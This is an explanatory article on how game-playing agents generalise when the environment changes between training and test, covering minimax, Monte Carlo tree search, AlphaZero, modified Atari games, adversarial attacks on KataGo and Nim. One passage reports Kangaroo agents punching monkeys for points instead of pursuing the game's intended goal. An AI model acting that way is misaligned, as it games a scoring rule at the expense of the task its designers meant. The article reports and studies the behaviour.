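# Testing generalisation in two-player games by changing the environment between training and test

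## Two-player games and the programs that learn to play them

Generalisation, in machine learning, is a program's ability to do well on cases it did not see in training. Researchers can test it directly in board games by training a program on one version of a game and then having it play a related version with a different starting board, board size, rule or goal. The program is called an agent, and its environment is everything that defines the game: the starting position, the board, the rules, the goal, the way the board is encoded as numbers and, from one player's point of view, the opponent. How much a change to any of these harms an agent's play depends on how the agent chooses its moves, and game-playing programs do this in a few different ways.

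### Policies, values and perfect play

Tic-tac-toe, checkers, chess and Go are two-player, zero-sum games of perfect information. Zero-sum means one player's gain is the other's loss. A win counts +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, and a draw counts 0. Perfect information means both players see everything relevant to the next move, unlike in poker, where each player holds cards the others cannot see.

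A policy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability for each legal move, in any position. Picking an empty square at random is an example of a poor policy. The value of a position is the result if both players play as well as possible from there on, counted here from the first player's side.

Suppose X, who moves first in tic-tac-toe, holds the top-left and top-middle squares, O holds the centre, and it is O's turn. If O takes any of the six empty squares except top-right, X completes the top row, so those five moves lead to positions worth +1. If O blocks at top-right, O also threatens a diagonal, so X has to block, and the forced blocks that follow end in a draw. The position after O's block is therefore worth 0. O chooses the move with the lowest value, so the position before O's move is also worth 0.

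Perfect play is a policy that never chooses a move that lowers the value of the player's position. Tic-tac-toe is a draw when both sides play perfectly, which a computer can prove by enumerating the positions. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, reports that the nine squares can be filled in 19,683 ways, since each has three possible contents. Of these, 5,478 are legal positions, and only 765 remain when rotations and reflections count as the same. Checkers has roughly 10^18 positions, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved, after months of computing, that it is also a draw under perfect play. Chess has about 10^47 positions and Go about 10^170, too many for any computer to list, so programs for these games estimate value instead.

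The value of a position depends on the environment's rules as well as on how the board looks. If a full tic-tac-toe board counts as a win for O instead of a draw, the value of the empty board drops from 0 to −1, because O can always force at least a draw under the old rules. A program that had stored the old values would now misjudge the empty board, even though it looks the same.

### Minimax

The reasoning in the tic-tac-toe example is called minimax. The player assumes the opponent will make the best reply to each move, and chooses the move that gives the best outcome under that assumption. Plaat illustrates it with a tree two moves deep. The first player has three moves, the opponent has three replies to each, and each of the nine resulting positions has a score, where higher is better for the first player.

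| First player's move | Scores after the three replies | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

The opponent will pick the lowest score in whichever row the first player enters. So A and C are each worth 1, B is worth 2, and minimax plays B. If V(s, a, b) is the score after the player makes move a from position s and the opponent replies with b, minimax chooses the a that maximises min over b of V(s, a, b). The two 6s don't affect the decision, since a competent opponent will never allow them. A player who expected random replies would choose C, because the rows average 3, 3 and 4.

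The minimax tree grows quickly with depth. A typical chess position offers about 35 moves, so looking two moves ahead means 1,225 positions and looking six ahead means nearly two billion. Programs reduce this work in part by skipping branches that cannot affect the result. Once the program has found that B is worth 2, it can reject C after seeing that the first reply to C is worth 1, without examining the other replies, worth 6 and 5. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as full minimax. In the best case, it cuts a tree with a million end positions down to about a thousand.

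Even so, the search must stop before the end of the game, and there the program needs an evaluation function, a formula that scores an unfinished position. For decades people wrote these formulas by hand, so the program's criteria for a good position all came from them. A chess formula might add up the pieces on each side and adjust for the safety of the king.

### Monte Carlo tree search

For Go, nobody found a formula that was both fast and good. In 2006, Rémi Coulom got around this by introducing Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows its tree one position at a time and spends more effort on moves that look promising. *Ensemble UCT Needs High Exploitation* (2015) divides each pass into four steps.

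1. Selection: starting from the current position (the root), the program follows moves already in the tree until it reaches the tree's edge.
2. Expansion: it adds one new position there.
3. Simulation: it plays random moves from the new position to the end of the game.
4. Backpropagation: it carries the result back along the path, and updates the visit count and the average result of every position on the way.

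The third step is also called playout. This name is clearer because researchers who work on AlphaZero, the method described below, use "simulation" to mean one whole pass through the tree and back.

Selection has to settle how often to try a move that has done badly so far. A common rule scores each move j as

w_j / n_j + C √(ln n / n_j)

where w_j is the number of wins through that move, n_j the number of visits to it, n the number of visits to its parent and C a constant. The first part rewards a good record. The second is a bonus for moves with few visits, and it keeps a move alive after an unlucky start.

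Plaat works through a small example with two moves, a and b, and C set to 1. The first pass adds move a and its playout ends in a win, while the second adds move b and ends in a loss. The rule then scores move a at 1.83 and move b at 0.83, so the third pass goes through move a and adds a position below it, which yields another win. The fourth does the same. After four passes, move a has three wins from three visits and move b has none from one. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest win rate, because a high win rate may come from only a few lucky playouts.

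MCTS averages where minimax takes the worst case, but its selection step corrects for the mistake that led to C in the table above. When the opponent is to move, the program selects replies that are good for the opponent, so visits to C would increasingly go to the reply worth 1 and pull C's average down towards it. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2006 that the estimate converges to the minimax value as the number of passes grows. Getting close to that value may take a very large number of passes, and real programs often stop after a thousand to ten thousand.

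In this plain form, MCTS involves no training. It needs the rules of the game and time to search, so if the rules change, it can play by the new ones immediately.

### AlphaZero's training loop

Random playouts are a crude way to judge a position. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, presented AlphaZero, a method from the company DeepMind that puts a neural network in their place. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. AlphaZero's network takes a position s and returns two things:

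(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is an estimate of the final result for the player to move. The policy network produces p and the value network produces v, though in AlphaZero they share most of their parameters. During search, p directs the selection step towards plausible moves, through a formula similar to the one above, and v replaces the playout. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of programs that combine MCTS with neural networks, therefore lists the third step as "evaluation".

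The network learns by self-play, in which the agent plays against copies of itself. Training uses no human games.

1. The parameters start at random values, so the first games are close to random play.
2. The program plays both sides of a game. In each position it runs an MCTS with the current network (800 simulations per move for AlphaZero) and records the share of visits that each move received. These shares form a list π, and the program draws its move at random in proportion to them.
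3. At the end of the game the rules determine the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
4. Every position of the game becomes a training example (s, π, z), with z counted for the player whose turn it was.
5. Gradient descent, a procedure that shifts the parameters in small steps so as to reduce an error, moves p towards π and v towards z.
6. The program plays its next games with the updated network.

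The loop makes progress because the search plays better than the network that guides it. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the difference for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points corresponds to a 75% chance of winning, the fully trained network rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search. So π is nearly always a better guide than p, and training p towards π gives the network some of the benefit of the search. The next search then starts from a better network and produces a better π.

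In self-play, an agent also always faces an opponent of its own strength, so the games get harder as it improves. A beginner that played a champion would lose every game and learn little from the losses. Plaat credits this progression from easy to hard with much of the method's speed.

The two copies could settle into a narrow set of games. To reduce this risk, the program adds random noise to the move probabilities at the root, in addition to the random draw in step 2. The noise and the draw widen the range of positions that come up in training, but they do not change the starting board.

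### The loss function

The error that gradient descent reduces is the loss function:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted result and the real one. If the player to move went on to win (z = 1) and the network had estimated 0.6, the term is 0.16. If the network had estimated −0.5, it would be 2.25, so the term is much larger for confident mistakes than for small ones.

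The second term, the cross-entropy, compares the network's move probabilities with the search's visit shares. It multiplies each share by the logarithm of the matching probability, adds up the products and reverses the sign. If a search of 800 visits gives a position's three legal moves 560, 160 and 80 visits, π is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A network that gives each move a probability of one third then scores 1.10, while one that matches π exactly scores 0.80, the lowest possible score for this π. Tan and Motani (2022), in *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, a study of how AlphaZero handles a board with one blocked square, describe this term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a related measure that would be zero for an exact match. The two measures differ by an amount that does not depend on the network, so using either one gives the same training.

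The third term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant c, which was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. It penalises large parameters and so discourages overfitting, in which a network fits chance features of its training examples at the expense of more general patterns. However, the penalty adds no information to the examples that self-play supplies, so if every training game starts from the same board, it provides none about other starting boards.

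### What the network learns and what the programmer supplies

Silver and colleagues introduced AlphaZero as a program that reached superhuman play with no knowledge except the rules, but it relies on those rules heavily. They report that its search uses the rules to work out the position that follows each move, to recognise when a game is over and to score it. The program also sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. The rules therefore act as a perfect simulator of the game, which the search uses at every step. The programmers also supplied the encoding, which lays the pieces out on a grid that matches the board. For AlphaGo Zero, they also built in the fact that a Go position keeps its value under rotation and reflection. AlphaZero omits this because it is false in chess.

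The parameters encode everything else, namely which moves are worth considering and which player has the better position. The program learns them entirely from self-play, and they are specific to one game. Silver and colleagues used the same learning method for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but trained a separate network for each.

An AlphaZero agent therefore has two sources of information about its game, the simulator and the network, and a change in the environment affects them differently. When a programmer edits the rules, the simulator changes at once, and every line of play that the search examines follows the new rules. The network still makes the judgements it learned under the old ones. In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) compare this to a self-driving car that plans routes with its navigator, guided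 by a network trained on an older street plan. They point out that standard AlphaZero assumes the environment does not change between training and test.

### Training, testing and generalisation

In machine learning, training means adjusting a program's parameters to reduce its error on a set of examples. Testing means fixing the parameters and measuring the program's performance, normally on examples that the developers held back from training. Tan and Motani explain the purpose of testing by comparing it to a classroom, where a good teacher sets an exam that differs in structure from the practice problems but draws on the same concepts.

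Suppose a pupil has practised on twenty problems about the area of rectangular fields. If the exam repeats those problems, the pupil can get full marks by memorising the answers, and the teacher will not find out whether the pupil knows the method. Problems with new lengths and widths require the method. An L-shaped field, which was not in any practice problem, also requires the pupil to see that it can be divided into two rectangles.

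Game-playing programs constantly meet positions that did not occur in their training. AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days and 4.9 million games, or roughly a billion positions at around 250 moves a game. Go has about 10^170 positions, so most games soon reach a new one. A table of remembered positions would be useless by then, so a network that still plays well must have learned regularities that hold across positions. But all of its training games started from the same empty 19×19 board, with the same rules and the same goal. To test whether the regularities also hold on a different board or under a different rule, researchers change the environment between training and test. They measure the generalisation gap, which is the average score in the training versions minus the average score in the test versions.

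## What chess, Go and Atari benchmarks measure

A same-environment benchmark tests an agent with the same rules, board and starting position it was trained on. Chess, Go and Atari 2600 video games are all used as benchmarks in this way. Tan and Motani object that a high score on such a test may show only that the agent has memorised a "model answer", and they extend this suspicion from Atari agents to AlphaZero. Whether the objection is fair depends on what repeats between training and test. Nearly everything repeated in the early Atari benchmark, but much less does in chess and Go.

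### The case for testing an agent in its training game

A chess program can be tested on the same game it trained on, because the rules and starting position stay the same and skill on a 9×9 board would not help it win. A program that reads X-rays, by contrast, has to work on new patients, so its developers would learn very little from testing it on its training X-rays. Plaat gives the aim of research on chess and Go as play stronger than that of the strongest humans. A match against a champion measures this directly, without a second version of the game. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one.

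Fixed rules also let researchers compare programs written decades apart, and compare programs with people, because all of them play the same game. Many AI researchers call games the "Formula 1" of their field for this reason, according to Queen Mary University of London's summary of a study of the game Nim, discussed below.

The Atari benchmark has a broader aim. Its software, the Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, lets an agent play dozens of old console games. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe it as a test of general competence, in which one learning algorithm should do well in as many games as possible without information about any particular game. They consider it an advantage that outsiders wrote the games, because researchers could not tailor the tasks to their own methods. They also recommend a form of held-out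 testing, in which developers tune an algorithm's settings on some of the games and report its scores on the others. This tests how general the algorithm is, but each trained agent still plays only the game it trained on, from the same start.

By that standard, narrow training still works well. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports a comparison on 16 Atari games of agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards, and general-purpose models that process images and text. The PPO agents ranked first in 14 of the games, so training on those games makes sense for anyone who only wants a high score in them.

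### Atari's fixed sequences

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. In the original benchmark, Machado and colleagues explain, each game started in the same state, and the state and the joystick input together determined what came next. If s_t is the state of the console at step t and a_t the input, then

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)

with the same s_0 every time. The final score therefore depends on the list of inputs and on nothing else. An agent that stumbled on a good list could replay it without looking at the screen and earn the same score again. Some of the games contain a generator of seemingly random numbers, but Tan and Motani point out that it always started from the same seed, so its "random" events also repeated.

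Atari agents usually choose an input once every four frames, so a five-minute game at 60 frames a second takes 4,500 inputs, a list that a computer can easily store. A policy that plays from a fixed list of inputs is open-loop, and one that uses the current state to choose each input is closed-loop.

DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN), the best-known of the trained agents, reached human-level scores on a large share of the Atari games in 2015. It chooses each input from the last few screens, so it was able to react to the game rather than replay a memorised list of inputs. But both approaches can earn the same score in a game that always unfolds in the same way, so a high score does not show which one an agent has learned.

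Researchers proposed several remedies between 2015 and 2018. The simplest was a random start. DQN's developers began each test game with a random number of idle inputs, up to 30, so that the agent took over at slightly different moments. Others started test games from points that human players had reached. Both measures vary only the start of the game. Once the agent takes over, the game is as deterministic as before, so in principle an agent could memorise one good sequence of inputs for each start.

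Machado and colleagues recommended "sticky actions" instead. At each step the console ignores the agent's new input with some probability and repeats the previous one. The usual probability is 0.25, so the console executes

- the new input a_t with probability 0.75
- the previously executed input with probability 0.25.

The disturbance continues throughout the game, so a fixed list of inputs fails. If the list contains 20 changes of input that must each take effect on time, the chance that all of them do is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. A paddle that moves late is in the wrong place for the next input on the list, but an agent that watches the screen can correct for the delay.

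Sticky actions rule out blind replay but little else, because the colours, enemies, layout and rules are the same in training and test. Agents normally train with sticky actions too, so the benchmark still tests them in the environment they trained in.

Many Atari cartridges came with extra modes and difficulty levels, which the 2017 version of the benchmark made available to agents. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested agents in modes other than the one they had trained in and found that DQN generalised only to a limited extent. They preferred these modes to custom variations because no experimenter had designed them. A different mode can change the opponents, objectives or rules, so this was already a test in a changed environment.

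### Modified Atari games in 2025 and 2026

A lower score in a harder mode is ambiguous, since people might also do worse there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore made the games easier. Its software, HackAtari, overwrites parts of the console's memory while a game runs and offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. In Space Invaders, another shifts the player's shields sideways by one or three pixels, which people often do not notice.

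The clearest case is Pong, a simple form of table tennis. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height roughly matches the ball's. An agent can earn a perfect score by watching either one. To find out which it uses, Blüml and colleagues froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. The ball stayed visible and moved as before, so the agent did not need the paddle. Earlier work by members of the same team had shown that agents lose much of their skill when the opponent disappears or behaves differently. Those agents had learned to return the ball partly by watching the opponent's paddle.

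Agents trained with several algorithms were tested on 17 games and about 30 variations without further training, and every type of agent lost a significant part of its score on the variations. A closer comparison with people used 15 games, with one variation each, and about 130 volunteers recruited online. Each volunteer practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. People's scores rose on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in one, and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation was a new maze. Among the agents that learned from screen images, those trained with an algorithm called IMPALA were the most robust, but even they lost more than half their score in 10 of the 15 games.

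The comparison between agents and people is uneven in two ways. The researchers chose variations in which most agents did worse and in which they expected people to do at least as well, so results from the 15 games don't show how often an arbitrary change would hurt performance. The volunteers also played the variation last and kept learning as they played, while the agents' parameters stayed fixed, so practice may explain part of the human gains. Neither point explains why an agent would get worse at crossing a road after the cars stop.

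Blind replay can't explain these failures either, because all of these agents had trained with sticky actions at a probability of 0.25, under which a fixed list of actions would already have failed. They had learned to respond to the screen, but their responses depended on details that happened to accompany the right move in the one version they trained on. Agents that received a list of the objects on the screen instead of the raw image coped well with changes of colour, but most changes to the gameplay still lowered their performance considerably.

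In October 2026, researchers at the same university extended these tests in *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026). They rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly instead of tampering with the console's memory. The new versions also run much faster, so an agent can train on 100 million steps of a game in under an hour on a single graphics processor. The team trained PPO agents on 15 standard games and tested them on modified ones. Performance fell in most cases and rarely rose. In several games, it fell when only the images of the objects were swapped and the gameplay stayed the same.

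Delfosse and colleagues also warn that some modifications do not make a meaningful test because they change the objective or the best way to play, and this applies to the 2025 results too. For example, their software can turn bonuses into penalties. If nothing on the screen shows the change, an agent that keeps collecting the former bonuses has not misunderstood the game. A similar problem arises in Kangaroo, where the player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to her child but also earns points by punching monkeys. Trained agents tend to punch monkeys instead of climbing, so a variation without monkeys removes their main source of points. The lower score then shows that the agents had learned a different goal from the one people see in the game, though the scoring rewarded it.

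### New positions under fixed rules in chess and Go

Chess and Go also keep the rules, board and starting position the same, but a memorised list of moves is little use because the opponent's moves also determine which positions arise. AlphaZero's 44 million training games in chess contained a few billion positions, a tiny fraction of all those possible, so by the middle of a game it is nearly always in a position that did not occur in training.

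Lookahead search helps with these new positions, but the network also handles many of them well by itself. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, report that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, occasionally beats strong human players without extensive search. The criticism that a program has memorised the game therefore applies much less to chess programs than to early Atari agents, though it is partly valid for the opening, where the same positions recur.

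A narrower criticism still stands, that the network's judgement is reliable only in the kinds of position that self-play produces. Zhou and Riis examined a position from a game between Leela and the program Stockfish in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela's policy network gave the correct first move a probability of 16.5% and a wrong one 35.9%. Its search then examined more than a million positions without finding the checkmate, which a conventional alpha-beta search would find almost instantly. Zhou and Riis also cite work from 2022 on KataGo, a Go program that uses a similar method, in which researchers found small changes to a position that caused the program to choose a bad move even though the best move stayed the same.

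### Opponents that train against one program

The opponent is part of the environment, and in chess and Go it always changes between training and test. AlphaGo, for example, had never played Lee Sedol before their match. Two-player benchmarks that keep the rest of the environment the same therefore still measure one kind of generalisation, from playing copies of the agent to playing others. But those other players are usually trying to play well, and good play has much in common whether it comes from them or from a copy.

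In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues froze KataGo's parameters and trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat it. The adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against the frozen KataGo instead of copies of itself, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. After training, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo stronger than any human. The rules, board and starting position were standard.

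The adversary is not a strong Go player, but it beats KataGo with a particular trap. It lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a ring of connected stones, and then it surrounds the ring from outside. A group is captured when it has no empty points left next to it. A competent human can see the danger to the ring well in advance, but KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and the adversary captures all of it at once. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won more than nine games in ten against a KataGo program. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had not trained against.

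The obvious defence is to add the trap to the training games. KataGo's developers did this, and the updated program learned to beat the original adversary. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One alternated for several rounds between training new adversaries and training KataGo against them. The other replaced KataGo's network with one of a different design, a vision transformer. Newly trained adversaries defeated all three defences, and the developers' updated version lost 91% of its games to one of them. Most of the successful new attacks were again variations on the ring.

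That last detail is the most relevant to whether KataGo has learned concepts, because a player who understood why a ring is vulnerable would be safe from all of its variations. KataGo seems instead to have learned to handle the examples it was shown and others close to them. It still beats every ordinary opponent, but the results show that "superhuman at Go" described its performance only against the opponents it had met. A benchmark of matches against good players could not have revealed this weakness.

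### Nim, a game with an answer key

In chess and Go, nobody knows the best move in most positions, so researchers have to infer an agent's weaknesses from its losses. Nim, by contrast, has a complete solution, which Charles Bouton published in 1901. The game starts with a row of heaps of counters. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

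The solution uses the binary form of the heap sizes. Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The player to move is losing if every column contains an even number of 1s, and winning otherwise. Here the eights column has one 1 and the ones column has five, so the player to move can win. The winning move is to take the whole heap of 9, which leaves an even number of 1s in every column. Any reply makes the number odd in at least one column, and the first player can then make every column even again.

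Parity (whether a count is odd or even) is hard for neural networks to learn from examples. Zhou and Riis explain the difficulty by imagining a partly covered board. In Go, the visible part still gives a fair idea of who is ahead. In Nim, one hidden heap can change who is winning, so the visible heaps give no hint of the answer. A network therefore can't build up a rule gradually from partial clues.

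In one study, AlphaZero-style agents trained on boards with five, six and seven heaps, where the heaps started with 1, 3, 5 counters and so on. The networks were then compared with the known answers on all positions of the five-heap game and 10,000 random positions of each larger game.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Search passes per move | Value network names the right winner | Policy network's first choice |
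|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% | Well above random |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Just over 60% | Smaller advantage over random |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50%, as good as a coin toss | Almost the same as random |

Even the largest of these games is tiny compared with chess. Zhou and Riis also rated each agent by its games against its own earlier versions, which is the usual measure of progress. These ratings rose during training, although the seven-heap agent's stalled after about 420 rounds. On their own, the ratings would have hidden much of the problem, because an agent can beat its earlier versions without being able to identify which player is winning.

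They distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the standard starting position against any opponent, while an expert finds the best move in every position that can arise. On a board that starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1, the first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of 2, because every remaining move then takes a single counter and the result is settled. A player can therefore be a champion on this board by memorising one move. An expert must also handle positions where some of the single counters have already gone, which means counting those that remain and taking two counters from the heap of 2 if the number is even, or one if it is odd.

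The trained agents showed the same split. From the five-heap start, the policy network assigned the winning move a probability of 97.9%. One move later, the opponent can face a board of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, where the only winning move is to take 7 from the last heap. The network assigned 97.4% to taking 8 instead. The search did not correct this mistake: the winning move received about one visit in 65,536 passes and about nine in four million. In a six-heap position where the network was wrong but less confident, the search did recover, with most of its visits going to the winning move by 65,536 passes.

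Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to find the cause. In the first, they replaced the neural network with a table that stored a separate entry for each position of the five-heap game. The table chose moves about twice as accurately as the network, which suggests that self-play had produced usable information that the network failed to learn. But the table was no better at predicting the winner, so this evidence applies only to the network's choice of moves. In the second experiment, each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. Parity no longer mattered, and the agent learned to play perfectly within ten rounds of training. This fits their explanation, but the comparison is not clean, because the best policy in that game is to take one counter every turn, which almost any learner would pick up quickly.

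Zhou and Riis say they did not search widely through network designs and settings, so a better-designed agent might do well at seven heaps. Their study shows that a test can expose a missing concept without changing the environment, since the rules and the starting board stayed the same throughout. The agents' failures showed up because this game, unlike most games worth playing, has an answer key, so the agents could be tested on positions from every part of the game, including those their own play seldom reached.

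### Representing the rule and learning it

Zhou and Riis blame a "representational bottleneck" in the neural network. This could mean that the network cannot express the rule, or that it could but does not learn to during training. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (November 2026), Garrido Merchán provides evidence on which is true by having a language model write every parameter of several game-playing networks from the rules alone, without training.

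One of these networks plays Nim with three piles of up to seven counters. Its key component compares two binary digits a and b and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1:

XOR(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The formula built from it gives 0 if both digits are 1, and 1 if only one of them is. By chaining this component, the network computes which columns are uneven and picks a move that evens them. It has 4,323 parameters and uses no search. Garrido Merchán tested it against every possible sequence of replies, and it never lost from any of the 448 positions in which the player to move can win.

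A small network can therefore represent the rule exactly, at least for three piles. This is not a complete surprise, since Zhou and Riis mention older networks with hand-set parameters that compute parity perfectly. They chose a network type that reads the board as a sequence because in theory it can do the same. Their network is also large enough, with more than 65,000 parameters in its main layer alone.

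This makes learning the more likely cause, but Garrido Merchán trained nothing, so the paper can't confirm it. The two networks also receive different inputs. The hand-built one gets each pile as three binary digits, which is already half of the solution, while Zhou and Riis's network gets a row with a 1 for each counter present and a 0 for each one removed, and would have to learn binary notation by itself. A direct test would be to train the hand-built design by self-play from random parameters, with the same input, and see whether it learns the rule.

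Wrong labels could plausibly explain how learning breaks down. Self-play labels a position as won if the player to move goes on to win the game, even if the position was lost and the opponent then blundered. Early in training both sides blunder constantly, so many labels are wrong. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier experiments, in which a modest share of wrong labels left a network only guessing at parity. A network that guesses cannot guide the search, so the search plays poorly and the next set of labels is no better than the last.

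A network can also get a perfect score by looking up stored answers, as Garrido Merchán's hand-built network for Wythoff's game does. Wythoff's game is a two-pile variant of Nim in which a player may also take the same number of counters from both piles at once. Its losing positions follow a formula based on the golden ratio, and the paper argues that no network of fixed size can compute that formula for piles of every size. The network therefore stores its answers in a table, with 57 entries for a game of 64 positions. It plays that game perfectly, as the Nim network plays Nim. The table doesn't cover larger piles, but no test limited to the 64 positions could distinguish it from a general rule.

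## Defining a changed test environment and measuring the loss of skill

Testing the Wythoff network on larger piles would show that it relies on a stored table. This would be a changed-environment test, which uses a version of the game that differs from every training version. A lower score on such a test is easy to misread because it can come from a harder game, a stronger opponent or chance, as well as from a lack of skill.

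### Contexts and the generalisation gap

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a family of related games with one extra variable, the context c, which picks out one version of the game. The context can change only between games. On a 7×7 board with one blocked square, for example, c could be the location of that square, which gives a family of 49 games. More generally, the context may affect the starting position, the rules, the rewards and the way the agent sees the board.

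The experimenter chooses one set of contexts for training, C_train, and another for testing, C_test. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, an agent usually trains on 200 levels and then faces the full range. If R(A, c) is the average score of agent A in context c, the generalisation gap is

G(A) = mean of R(A, c) over C_train − mean of R(A, c) over C_test

An agent that scores 95% with the blocked square in its training locations and 70% in the test locations has a gap of 25 percentage points.

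A small gap does not prove skill, because a player that moves at random does about equally badly in training and test, so its gap is close to zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend the test score as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, for instance to choose between agents with similar test scores. Averages can also hide uneven results that scores for individual boards would show. An agent that wins every game on 36 of 48 test boards and loses every game on the other 12 averages 75%, the same as an agent that scores 75% on each board.

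The survey covers single agents and leaves out games between learning players, though it notes that an opponent can mathematically count as part of the environment. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, a study of training for competitive two-player games, write the result as a function of both players and the environment. In the same way, let R(A, B, c) be the average score of agent A against opponent B in context c, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The gap becomes

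G(A, B) = mean of R(A, B, c) over C_train − mean of R(A, B, c) over C_test

B has to be the same player in both terms, and A should move first in half the games of each context, since the first move is often an advantage. If B is a copy of A, then A averages 50% in every context, because the two copies share one point per game. The gap is then zero however badly A plays on the new board.

### Whether the old best moves stay best

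Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose that a sound test should have a single policy that is optimal in every training and test version. Otherwise, an agent that had mastered the training version would still make mistakes in the test version, and those mistakes would not show that it had learned badly. Some changes to a board game meet this condition better than others.

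| Change | Example | Do the old best moves stay best? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Go with six stones already on the board | Yes, in every position that both versions share |
| Board size | Tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board | Some local patterns carry over, but the overall plan may change |
| Rules | Nim with a limit of three counters per turn | Often not, and some become illegal |
| Goal | Nim in which whoever takes the last counter loses | Depends on the goal; in this example, yes until near the end |
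| Encoding | New numbers for the same pieces | Yes, after translation into the new numbers |
| Opponent | A weaker player | Yes against best replies, though other moves may now win more |

A new starting position is the simplest change to the test environment, because the best move depends on the position and the rules, not on earlier moves. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) divides new starts into reachable and unreachable ones. A start is reachable if some sequence of actions in training could have led to it. For example, a Go position with six stones is reachable from the empty board. A board with a blocked square in a new place is unreachable, because no move can shift that square.

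A later paper, *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024), notes that "generalisation" may be the wrong word for success on reachable starts, since an agent that had memorised the best action in every reachable position would also succeed. Chess and Go have far too many positions to memorise, so the objection applies mainly to small games. The 2023 experiments suggest that reachable and unreachable starts are related in practice. An agent trained on 40 starting states in a small four-room maze and then faced 40 new ones. More exploration during training improved its results on both reachable starts and unreachable ones, where the layout of the rooms was new.

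Changing the board size can change the best strategy for a game. Tic-tac-toe is a draw under perfect play on a 3×3 board, but on a 4×4 board, with three in a row still enough to win, the first player can force a win on the third move. The player starts on one of the four central squares, and the opponent's reply can block its row or its column but not both. The player then places a second mark next to the first, in the middle of the free line, and the opponent can block only one end. An agent that had learned to play safely for a draw would have the wrong strategy. The larger board also has 16 squares instead of 9, while Kirk and colleagues' formalism assumes that the set of possible actions stays the same. An experimenter can satisfy this assumption by defining the moves for the largest board and making the extra moves illegal on smaller boards.

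Changes to the rules or the goal may not be visible on the board. In Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, a limit of three counters per turn rules out the winning move, which is to take the whole heap of 9. If instead whoever takes the last counter loses, the same move still wins, and the best play differs only near the end, as when a single heap of 2 is left and the player should now take one counter instead of both. A network whose only input is the heaps can't distinguish these games, so no setting of its parameters would give the best play in all of them.

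Irpan and Song give a similar example of a simulated robot whose input contains the positions and speeds of its joints but not the strength of gravity. They advise giving the agent all the information it needs to choose the best action, either by adding the context to its input or by letting it use the history of play. None of the 55 test environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey varies only the goal. One difficulty with varying the goal is that the designer must decide how to tell the agent about the new goal.

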